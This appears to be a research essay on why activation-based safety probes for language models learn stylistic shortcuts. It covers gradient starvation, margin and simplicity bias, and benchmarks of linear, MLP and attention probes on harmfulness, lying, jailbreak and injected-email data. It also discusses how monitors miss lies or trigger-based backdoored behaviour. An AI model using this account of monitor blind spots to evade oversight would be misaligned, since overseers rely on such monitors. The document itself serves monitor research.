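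In other cases a strong penalty works best on familiar data. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recounts an earlier result that the best penalty is infinite for two equally large classes with the same normally distributed noise in every direction. Since no feature is noisier than another, the probe gives more weight to the one with the larger shift.

Neither logistic regression nor difference of means is consistently better on real activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained both kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using a strong penalty for logistic regression. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, with scores averaged over tokens, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 and difference of means 0.737. Logistic regression also did best on role-played lies (0.706), but difference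 of means did best on another deception dataset (0.992) and on sycophantic answers to arithmetic questions (0.879). Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether the sycophancy probes had merely learned to spot replies that echo the user. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found almost equal mean AUROCs on medical questions, 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for difference of means. In one writing style, however, difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.070 on average.

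This is roughly what we would expect from the algebra if the balance of signal and noise differs between datasets. But neither experiment isolated a known shortcut, so we can't tell from the scores which features the probes used.

### Gradient starvation

Most probes learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. With cross-entropy loss, each training example pulls on the weights with a force of

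$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{z}}$$

where $z$ is the example's score, counted as positive when it is on the correct side. If the weights start at zero, every example pulls with a force of 0.5, and the first step goes along the difference of means. Logistic regression therefore starts out as the simple probe above.

In the noiseless example with shifts of 3 and 1, the weight on the shortcut grows three times as fast as the weight on the intended feature. When the weights reach 3 and 1, each training example has a score of 5, with 4.5 points from the shortcut and 0.5 from the intended feature. The pull has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007 by then, so learning has almost stopped. Without the shortcut, the intended feature would have needed a weight of 10 to reach the same score, ten times the weight it has here.

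This is gradient starvation: once one feature has lowered the loss, little gradient remains for the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave a definition based on a feature's strength. If $s_1$ is the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ is the network's response to another at the end of training, the first starves the second when

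$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making one of two features stronger reduces what a network learns about the other. The paper proves this for interacting features of different strength in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

It also gives a small demonstration in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly in horizontal position, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. After a small shift made horizontal position alone just sufficient to separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

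Gradient starvation depends on the shortcut and the intended feature appearing in the same examples. A conflict case with a score of −4 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.98, about 147 times that of a training example with a score of 5. Even a small share of conflict cases can therefore dominate the later stages of training, but a probe can respond to them without learning the intended feature.

### Drifting towards the largest margin

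Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so without a penalty on their size, the weights keep growing even after the probe classifies every training example correctly. Probes often do classify every training example correctly, because a linear boundary can almost always separate the classes when there are fewer examples than numbers in an activation.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that as the weights grow, their direction approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. This happens because the nearest examples gradually come to dominate the gradient. An example with a score of 1 contributes about twice as much as one with a score of 2. If all the weights become ten times as large, the scores become 10 and 20, and the nearer example contributes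 about 22,000 times as much.

In the noiseless example, a boundary that uses only harmfulness lies 0.5 from the nearest training example, and one that uses only the command form lies 1.5 away. The direction $a + b$ gives the largest margin, 1.58, so maximizing the margin divides the weight exactly as the difference of means does. With noise, the margin depends on the hardest examples rather than the averages, but a feature that leaves a wider gap between the classes still gets more weight.

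This tendency toward large margins is useful on familiar data. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain why logistic regression predicts well on new examples. But the standard guarantees for large margins assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and conflict cases do not.

Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers plain gradient descent. A fixed penalty or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam generally leads to a direction other than the one with the largest margin. Gradient descent also approaches that direction very slowly, so a probe trained for an ordinary number of steps may end with a margin far below the largest possible.

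That slowness matters when the training data include some conflict cases. In the noiseless example, adding one benign command and one harmful question is enough for the largest-margin boundary to put no weight on the shortcut, because any such weight would bring both examples closer to the boundary. But *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that gradient descent takes a long time to reach that boundary. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, the first steps increase its weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, so 95% agreement gives 90% of the increase that perfect agreement would. Later steps must undo this with ever weaker gradients, and the shortcut's contribution relative to the intended feature's shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, it halves between a thousand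 and a million steps, and takes until a trillion steps to halve again.

Real data also have more complicated shapes, so even the largest-margin boundary may use the shortcut. A large training set contains more unusual examples than a small one, and some of them lie close to any boundary that uses only the intended feature. Most of these hard examples belong to the majority, where the shortcut agrees with the label. Putting weight on the shortcut moves them away from the boundary. It also moves the conflict cases closer, but those are few and usually start farther away. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can fail this way even if the intended feature predicts the label perfectly.

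Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 numbers each. One number gave the label exactly. Another was a shortcut on a scale ten times as large, which agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The model got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had fitted the training examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label by memorising their noise, and it was right on only about 30% of new examples of that kind.

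Puli and colleagues' linear model had fewer weights than training examples, so excess capacity can't explain its heavy reliance on the shortcut. They attribute it to a preference for large margins and propose losses that don't reward them. But linear models don't always rely on shortcuts this heavily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found them "relatively unbiased" on its synthetic data, and found a clear bias only in models with a hidden layer.

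### Ranking 37 text features by strength

A 2026 experiment on feature strength measured which of two correlated features a classifier relies on when trained on real activations. The researchers defined 37 two-valued features of text, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and truthful or lying. For each contest between two features, they trained a classifier on two combinations, such as Spanish code against English prose, and tested it on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable, and running each with the correlation in both directions gave 1,326 contests.

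Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the labels. The main probe was a linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B's activations, averaged over each passage. The result of each contest was the probe's log-odds in favour of one feature over the other, averaged over the two kinds of conflict case.

The researchers then gave each feature a single strength $s$, chosen so that $s_A - s_B$ matched the result of a contest between features $A$ and $B$ as closely as possible, much as chess ratings predict games. To test these strengths, they left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. They predicted the right winner for 96.5% of pairs. The results were also consistent. When $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, $A$ beat $C$ 99.7% of the time.

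One number per feature is enough because, in the difference-of-means calculation, the score of a conflict case, $(|a|^2 - |b|^2)/2$, is a difference between two strengths that each depend on only one feature. The measured strengths closely followed how far each feature moved the average activation, even for unusual features such as a planted random string. The fit is not exact, partly because real features are not purely additive.

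Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters), which are properties of the whole text, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A monitor is therefore likely to learn the style if one of these weak features coincides with a stylistic difference in its training data.

The researchers made the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant falsehood, but this changed the winner in only one of 663 contests. Across the features they could intensify, the probe's log-odds moved by 0.22 on average, while clear-cut contests often had margins of 5 to 20. Averaging over the passage therefore probably doesn't explain why lying was weak, even though one false claim was enough for a passage to count as a lie.

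Probing a different layer didn't help much either. Lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom of the ranking at every depth, although harmfulness changed rank more in the middle layers, where language was also weaker. The ranking was almost the same in four other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs. Counterexamples in the training data helped the weaker feature, but naming that feature in a prompt hardly changed the probes.

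The safety features in this experiment differ from those most monitors target. "Harmfulness" meant that a passage gave harmful advice, not that a user asked for something harmful. Claude wrote the lies, so the probes read the activations of a model processing another model's false statements. Activations may shift by a larger or smaller amount when a model itself lies.

The author says that AI tools did most of the work and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. The biggest worry is the generated passages, which got only spot checks. Flaws in those passages could easily change a particular feature's rank, but they threaten the link between strength and activation shift less, because the algebra predicts that link for any set of texts.

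## Why might a larger probe make the same choice?

The linear probes in the last section relied on the shortcut because it moved the activations further than the intended feature did. An MLP can do more than add up directions, so it might seem able to find a better rule. The argument against expecting this has four steps:

1. A linear probe already fits the training data.
2. A larger probe can still express the shortcut rule, and it adds other rules that fit equally well.
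3. The training data can't decide between rules that fit equally well, so the training procedure decides.
4. Training favours features that are simple or easily available, whatever the size of the probe.

The first three steps follow almost from logic alone, although each can fail under certain conditions. The last step is an empirical claim, and most of the evidence for it comes from image classifiers and synthetic data.

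### What extra capacity adds

Linear safety probes usually fit data that resembles their training data well, as Fomin's did in cross-validation, so a larger probe has almost no mistakes to correct.

A larger probe can also copy a smaller one. For any number $z$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$$

so an MLP needs only two hidden units to reproduce any linear probe, including one that detects commands.

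In the example of harmful commands and benign questions, the training data settle what to do with two of the four kinds of request and leave the other two open. That makes four possible rules, with $h$ and $c$ standing for harmfulness and command form as before:

| Rule | Harmful question | Benign command | Flag if this is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag what is harmful | Flagged | Not flagged | $h$ |
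| Flag commands | Not flagged | Flagged | $c$ |
| Flag only what is both | Not flagged | Not flagged | $h + c - 1$ |
| Flag what is either | Flagged | Flagged | $h + c + 1$ |

All four are linear. An MLP could also express "exactly one of the two", but that rule gives harmful commands and benign questions the same label, so it doesn't fit the training data. For these two features, the larger probe therefore has the same choices as the linear one. Its additional rules use other properties of the texts or fit the boundary to individual examples.

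Training examples where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree would favour the intended feature, because a probe that relied on the shortcut would get them wrong. But a large enough probe can memorise a few of these examples and use the shortcut for everything else, so extra capacity can weaken the only evidence against the shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which a feature is simpler if it takes fewer cuts along the number line to separate the classes. Their simple feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so it needs one cut. In their complex features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, which takes four or six cuts. Each feature predicts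 the label perfectly on its own.

To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled one set of features between examples and left the rest unchanged. In the most lopsided test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and the network had one layer of 2,000 hidden units. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's ranking of the examples to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex features made no difference.

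The network was large enough and had enough data to use the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones. Training several networks independently and combining their outputs, another way of adding capacity, didn't help because they all relied on the same simple feature.

The networks still relied on the simple feature when doing so lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every seven-band feature was still perfect. Networks with one or two hidden layers got 98% to almost 100% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones. They had evidently memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of switching to a seven-band feature.

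Image classifiers behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify by the digit alone, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

These results are puzzling if training leads to the largest margin, because a boundary that used all 250 features would lie much further from the examples. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) helps explain them. In a network with a hidden layer, training maximises the margin for a given total size of the weights in both layers. Using some of that total for a complex feature leaves less for the simple one, which can reduce the overall margin.

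They proved this for extremely wide networks on data whose features vary independently within each class. One feature separates the classes with a single cut and a wide enough gap, while the others need several cuts. If training converges, the network depends only on the simple feature, however many complex ones there are. The learned function needs just two hidden units and makes the same decisions as a linear rule.

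Their experiments come close to the situation of a probe. They froze a ResNet-50, an image network trained on a large collection of photographs, and trained a small network with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 output features. Then they looked for a few directions in those features that determined the small network's answers. To test the directions, they kept one picture's values along them and took everything else from another picture:

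| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy on whole pictures | Accuracy on mixed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette (everyday objects) | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Ten-class Imagenette | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Digits stacked on photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% |

A linear probe for two classes uses exactly one direction, so one or a handful of linear probes could do most of what these 100-unit networks did. Morwani and colleagues also trained new networks on what remained after removing the directions the first networks used. The new networks still classified well, so the first ones had left useful information unused. However, using few directions does not necessarily mean using a shortcut. The three directions on Waterbirds could describe the bird, the background or both, and the experiment did not determine which.

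### Which feature is simplest?

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures in which an object's colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed these features freely, to see which one each network had learned. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied most on colour, consistently across ten random initialisations.

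They then estimated how complex each feature was by finding the smallest convolutional network that could learn it from the pictures. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 parameters weren't enough for orientation. The convolutional network preferred the features in the same order.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for simple rules by saying that more of a network's possible weight settings produce them. A network with randomly chosen weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple rule that fits. As evidence, they took networks that used shape, size or orientation, disturbed their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. With larger disturbances, these networks increasingly switched to colour, while networks that started out using colour kept using it. A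 bigger network can represent more complicated rules, but it also has many more weight settings that implement the simple one.

For a probe, though, a feature's simplicity depends on how the activations represent it. Recognising a harmful request from raw text may take a lot of computation, but the language model has already done that computation. If harmfulness and command form each lie along a direction, a probe can separate either one with a single linear boundary, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition. Simplicity bias then gives no reason to expect the probe to rely on the shortcut, command form, over harmfulness. Which feature it relies on depends on something else, such as how far each one moves the activations.

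### Availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call this second factor availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature, as opposed to how well the feature predicts the label. Their synthetic data contained two noisy features, each along its own direction in a 100-dimensional space. The intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. They made the shortcut less accurate but multiplied its scale by up to 64.

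Because both features carry some information, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a model relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. Linear models relied on it only slightly more. Models with a hidden layer relied too much on the shortcut, which was the larger feature, and sometimes used it more than the better predictor. Adding layers increased the excess.

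This result differs from the last section, where linear probes favoured the larger feature, because of the noise. Multiplying a feature by 64 also multiplies its noise by 64, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. With 3,200 training examples for 100 dimensions, a linear model can estimate the noise and undo the scaling, much like the noise-weighted probe. A strongly regularised probe on 8,000 dimensions can't do this nearly as well. Linear safety probes may therefore still prefer large features, but the result is evidence against the idea that adding a hidden layer would remove such a preference.

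Hermann and colleagues also offer a theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If $a_i$ is the scale of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ is its average value in the positive class before scaling, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The product $a_i\mu_i$ is half the distance between the class averages along that feature. The comparison is therefore the same as for the difference-of-means probe, which relies more on the feature with the larger squared shift. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory, because the theory relies on several approximations and the effect it predicts is subtle.

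*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds the same pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. A network learns labels fastest when they line up with the kernel's strongest components. In the ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the true labels did, even though the shortcut predicted the training labels less well. This analysis measures what a whole network would learn quickly if all its weights could change, so it applies to probes only by analogy.

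### Changing the preference

Simplicity bias depends partly on a network's activation function, so gradient descent does not make it inevitable. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the bias by replacing ReLU with functions of other shapes. They found these functions automatically, using an inner loop that trained a network with a fixed activation function and an outer loop that adjusted the function to improve the next network's performance on validation data.

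One of their tests used pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, as in Shah and colleagues' work but with ten classes. An ordinary ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph gave the right answer. With the same training pictures and the rest of the architecture unchanged, one learned activation function made networks rely more on the photograph, and another made them rely more on the digit.

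Accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit. The method also needed validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the information about which feature was intended still came from conflict cases in the data.

Citing earlier work, Teney and colleagues note that making a network wider changes its capacity, meaning which functions it can express, but not its preference, meaning which functions it tends to learn. Their own activation functions changed the preference at a fixed width. On this account, an MLP probe with 1,000 ReLU units has more capacity than one with 100 but much the same preference.

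### When capacity makes the shortcut worse

The argument so far implies that a larger probe will do no better than a smaller one, but it can do worse when the training data contains a few conflict cases. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied models trained with reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight in the loss, regardless of its size.

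Their Waterbirds experiment resembles a probe of adjustable size. They passed each picture through a frozen ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random ReLU features from its output, and fitted a linear classifier to them. The best small model used 90 random features and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training picture had a worst-group error of 42.4% at best, although their average error was lower. On CelebA, where they trained whole networks, worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to more than 60% in the widest.

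For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 training requests follow the shortcut and the other 50 are conflict cases. The probe can detect the command form perfectly, but its harmfulness signal is noisy, so it judges harmfulness correctly for 84% of the requests in each group.

| | Rule based on command form | Rule based on harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training error if every request counts equally | 5% | 16% |
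| Training error if every group counts equally | 50% | 16% |
| Requests to memorise for a perfect fit | 50 | 160 |

A small probe can't memorise, so it makes some errors whichever rule it uses. The command rule gives the lower training error under ordinary training, but reweighting changes this in favour of the harmfulness rule. A large probe can reach zero training error with either rule, so reweighting becomes irrelevant. It then tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, which is the command rule with 50 exceptions, because each memorised request requires additional weight.

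Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise features that can be used to memorise training examples. Under their conditions, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model without the noise features stays below one quarter. They also point out that once a model separates the training data, reweighting doesn't change its largest-margin boundary.

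Whether added capacity does harm depends on the data. In simulations, larger models did worse only when conflict cases were rare enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the intended feature. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models had the best worst-group accuracy. If a training set has no conflict cases, there are none to reweight or memorise, so a small probe has no advantage over a larger one.

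A linear probe may already count as large in this sense. With 8,000 activations per text and 5,000 training texts, it can usually separate the classes and memorise exceptions. It would then already be past the threshold that mattered in these experiments, so replacing it with an MLP wouldn't cross that threshold. A probe restricted to a few dozen dimensions would be closer to the small models that did well.

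### Does a bigger model always do worse?

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, replied that large networks are not the problem in themselves, because they could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones if corrected after training. They trained large image networks in the ordinary way and then applied one of two corrections. One retrained only the final classifier, as deep feature reweighting does. The other left the network unchanged and used a different decision threshold for each value of the shortcut feature.

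In the difference-of-means example, with shifts of 3 and 1, harmful commands scored 5 on average and benign commands 4, while harmful questions scored −4 and benign questions −5. Thresholds of 4.5 for commands and −4.5 for questions classify all four averages correctly, which a single threshold at zero does not. Using two thresholds requires a way to recognise the shortcut in each new text, and the probe must have given the intended feature some weight. If the probe's score did not depend on that feature at all, as in Shah and colleagues' networks, no threshold could recover it.

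Menon and colleagues' result is less encouraging for probes than for whole networks. They attribute the failure to the final classifier and find that the features it receives are reasonably good. In an activation monitor, the language model supplies the features and the probe is the final classifier. The result therefore suggests that the activations may well contain the information required for monitoring, but it gives no reason to expect a larger probe trained on the same data to find it.

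In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training, which uses no group labels. Across several image and text architectures, larger models did no worse than smaller ones on the worst group and sometimes did better. This fits with Sagawa and colleagues' results, where small models had an advantage only under reweighting. But a larger network can also compute better features, especially if it has been pretrained, whereas a larger probe reads the same activations as a smaller one.

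### When a linear probe cannot read the intended feature

The argument's first step fails if no linear probe fits the data. Suppose a language model's activations represent whether a claim is true ($u = +1$) or false ($u = -1$), and whether the model affirms it ($v = +1$) or denies it ($v = -1$). The model lies when its answer doesn't match the truth. If nothing in the activations represents lying directly, the probe has to work it out from $u$ and $v$:

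| Claim | Model's answer | $u$ | $v$ | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Affirms | +1 | +1 | No |
| True | Denies | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| False | Affirms | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| False | Denies | −1 | −1 | No |

This pattern is known as exclusive or, or XOR. A linear probe computes $w_1u + w_2v + b$. The scores of the two lies add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive if both are to be above zero. The scores of the two honest answers also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative if both are to be below zero. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, and more data would not help. An MLP needs only two hidden units:

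$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u - v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - u) - 1$$

This equals 1 for both lies and −1 for both honest answers.

Capacity is necessary here, but it may not be enough. Suppose the lies in the training data are also longer than the honest answers. A length threshold then predicts the label, and simplicity bias would lead the MLP to use length instead of the XOR rule. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the complex features only after the simple one was removed. An MLP is therefore most likely to help when the intended feature is nonlinear and no simpler feature in the training data also predicts the label.

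A developer can check whether capacity is the problem by training a linear probe and an MLP probe on data in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the linear probe does well on new examples, the intended feature was linearly readable. If only the MLP does well, the linear probe's limited capacity was part of the problem. The successful linear probes in Ying et al. and von Klinski et al. suggest that truth and lying can be linearly readable.

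### What the probe learns by itself

An MLP's higher score can also mislead, because a flexible probe may be computing something that the language model doesn't compute. If the activations encode only which word the model is reading, a large enough probe can memorise a label for each word. It will then appear to have found a property that the model represents.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to test how well a probe can memorise labels. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be class 3 and "run" always class 7. The language model can't have learned these assignments, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real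 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

If a linear probe scored 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task, its selectivity would be 35 points. An MLP probe that scored 96% and 85% would have a selectivity of only 11 points, and its extra point of accuracy on the real task would be weak evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that MLP probes popular at the time had low selectivity. Dropout, a common restriction that randomly switches off units during training, did not improve selectivity, but other restrictions did.

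A developer of a harmfulness monitor could adapt control tasks by giving each topic or source a random label. A probe that predicts these labels well on new texts from the same sources can learn arbitrary associations with topic or source. But control tasks don't show whether a probe uses a shortcut. A linear probe that relies only on whether a request is phrased as a command could still be highly selective, because the language model represents that feature.

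### Expressing a rule and learning it

A probe may also be large enough to express the right rule but unable to learn it from examples. Haralambiev (2026) argues this in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* using pseudorandom functions, which are rules with a secret key whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the key. A neural network can express such a rule, and a large one can memorise its outputs on every training example. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it would still do no better than guessing on new examples, because doing better would mean distinguishing the outputs from random ones without the key.

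Haralambiev applies this to models whose harmful behaviour follows a trigger of that complexity, and concludes that more expressive probes would mainly overfit. The step from texts to activations is doubtful, because a model that acts on a trigger must compute whether the trigger is present. Its activations may therefore contain the answer, which even a linear probe could then read. The proof covers activations only if someone without the key could compute them too. Haralambiev also accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler. His experiments used only difference-of-means probes, so they don't test whether capacity helps. The argument does support a more general conclusion that if the activations offer no signal that a probe can learn from the available examples, a larger probe can improve its training score without detecting anything new.

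## What happens when safety probes are made larger?

A larger probe can differ from a smaller one by expressing more functions of the same activations, reading more tokens or layers, or combining the same tokens differently, for instance by taking the highest score instead of the average. Few experiments vary only one of these. When researchers add capacity alone, results on unfamiliar data usually change little and sometimes get worse. The big improvements come mostly from probes that also read different tokens or layers or combine them differently, though in one case new training data produced a similar improvement.

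### More capacity on the same activations

In their study of reworded requests, Wang and colleagues mainly used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximizes the margin between classes. On activations from Gemma-3-4B, they also trained logistic regression and a higher-capacity probe, an MLP with 100 hidden units. All three were 99.0% accurate on familiar data. On harmless texts that GPT-4o had made by swapping out dangerous words, their accuracy fell to between about 23% and 30%, so even the MLP flagged at least 70% of these texts.

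After GPT-4o also changed the sentence pattern, the MLP labelled 90.2% of the texts correctly and the SVM 82.7%. The MLP may have depended slightly less on the pattern, or it may just have flagged fewer unfamiliar texts of any kind.

Fomin compared logistic regression with an MLP of 512 hidden units on far more data, using the same Llama-3.1-8B activations for both. With one dataset left out at a time, logistic regression classified 81.8% of prompts correctly and the MLP 80.1%. The gap in pooled AUROC was larger, with 0.912 for logistic regression and 0.841 for the MLP.

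These averages hide a mixed picture. The MLP was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets and tied on two:

| Dataset left out | Logistic regression | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Yanismiraoui (jailbreaks in several languages) | 55.8% | 45.6% |
| LLMail (attacks hidden in emails) | 71.4% | 45.8% |
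| Enron (benign emails) | 82.6% | 81.1% |

The MLP's average is lower only because of LLMail. Without it, the MLP would be slightly ahead, with 83.7% correct compared with 82.9% for the linear probe. The LLMail result also depends heavily on which layer and token position the probe reads. Across these choices, the linear probe's recall on LLMail varied from 24% to 84%, much more than the gap between the two probes.

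The drop in pooled AUROC may partly reflect differences in scale between training runs rather than worse ranking. Still, the MLP improved detection little on HarmBench, where both probes missed more than half of the harmful requests.

The training method mattered more than the hidden layer in this collection. Fomin also tested a classifier that only measures how far a prompt's activation lies from the average malicious and average benign activations, adjusted for covariance. It classified 76.0% of prompts correctly, 5.8 points fewer than logistic regression. It fell furthest behind on attacks hidden in other material, including LLMail, but gave fewer false alarms on the Enron emails.

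*Probing for Knowledge Attribution* (2026) found that a higher-capacity MLP probe fell to chance on new data where a linear probe did not.

### Reading the whole text

In the high-stakes experiments of McKenzie and colleagues, the last-token probe did badly, but the best probes, which all read every token, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on outside datasets. A plain average over the tokens was nearly as good as learned attention, so most of the benefit came from reading every token rather than from added capacity.

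That benefit may have nothing to do with shortcuts. A sentence early in a conversation may show that somebody's health is at stake, and the activation at the last token may retain little of that information. A probe that reads every token gets this evidence directly, but it also gets more evidence about format, language and style.

### Very long prompts on Gemini

In their main comparison, Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes all read the activations of every token at one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but differed in how they turned those activations into a score.

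The training data consisted of short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. The benign examples included ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a past breach worked. The test data also included jailbreaks and very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by combining a request with whole code repositories, and the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

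The table gives error rates for five probes. Kramár and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each probe on validation data.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, short hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
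| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |

The plain average misses attacks in long prompts because it dilutes them. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, they make up 1/9,000 of the average. Even if each of them scored 90 points above the rest, the average would rise by only 0.01.

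Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but some harmless stretch is more likely to score high by accident in a long prompt. The second probe in the table has the same trained weights as the first and differs only in reporting the highest value of a moving average along the text. This change nearly eliminated missed long attacks but raised the false alarm rate on benign conversations about security from 8.2% to 75.4%.

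Comparing the two linear probes helps explain why the attention probe did so well on jailbreaks. Switching to a moving average cut missed jailbreaks from 70.5% to 3.0% without adding any weights, so much of the linear probe's failure came from how it averaged. But the attention probe missed only 2.4%, without the extra false alarms that the moving average caused. Its learned weighting, or the small MLP before it, evidently contributed something that changing the linear probe's average could not. This is one of the clearest cases of a richer probe generalising better from the same training data.

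Kramár and colleagues handled long prompts by applying attention within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window score. This probe caught 97% of long attacks after training only on short prompts. Its overall error was 2.64%, compared with 3.53% for plain attention and 6.18% for the plain linear probe. This measure is a weighted average that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. When they resampled those runs, the windowed probe beat the plain linear probe every time and the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time.

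Changing the training data improved results as much as changing the probe's design. After training on long prompts as well, the ordinary attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 87.9%, and its overall error fell to 2.38%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the probe already had enough capacity. However, adding long prompts made training take 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe did about as well with much less training compute, and they chose it for their further experiments, but the error bars were too wide for them to recommend any single design.

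Adding attention heads, which increases capacity without changing the span, did not help. Kramár and colleagues tested three designs in a standard version and a version with 20 heads, and the overall error was higher with 20 heads each time:

| Design | Standard version | 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention within windows, highest window score | 2.64% | 2.74% |
| Attention within windows in training, highest token score in use | 2.50% | 4.50% |
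| Highest token score in both training and use | 5.35% | 38.14% |

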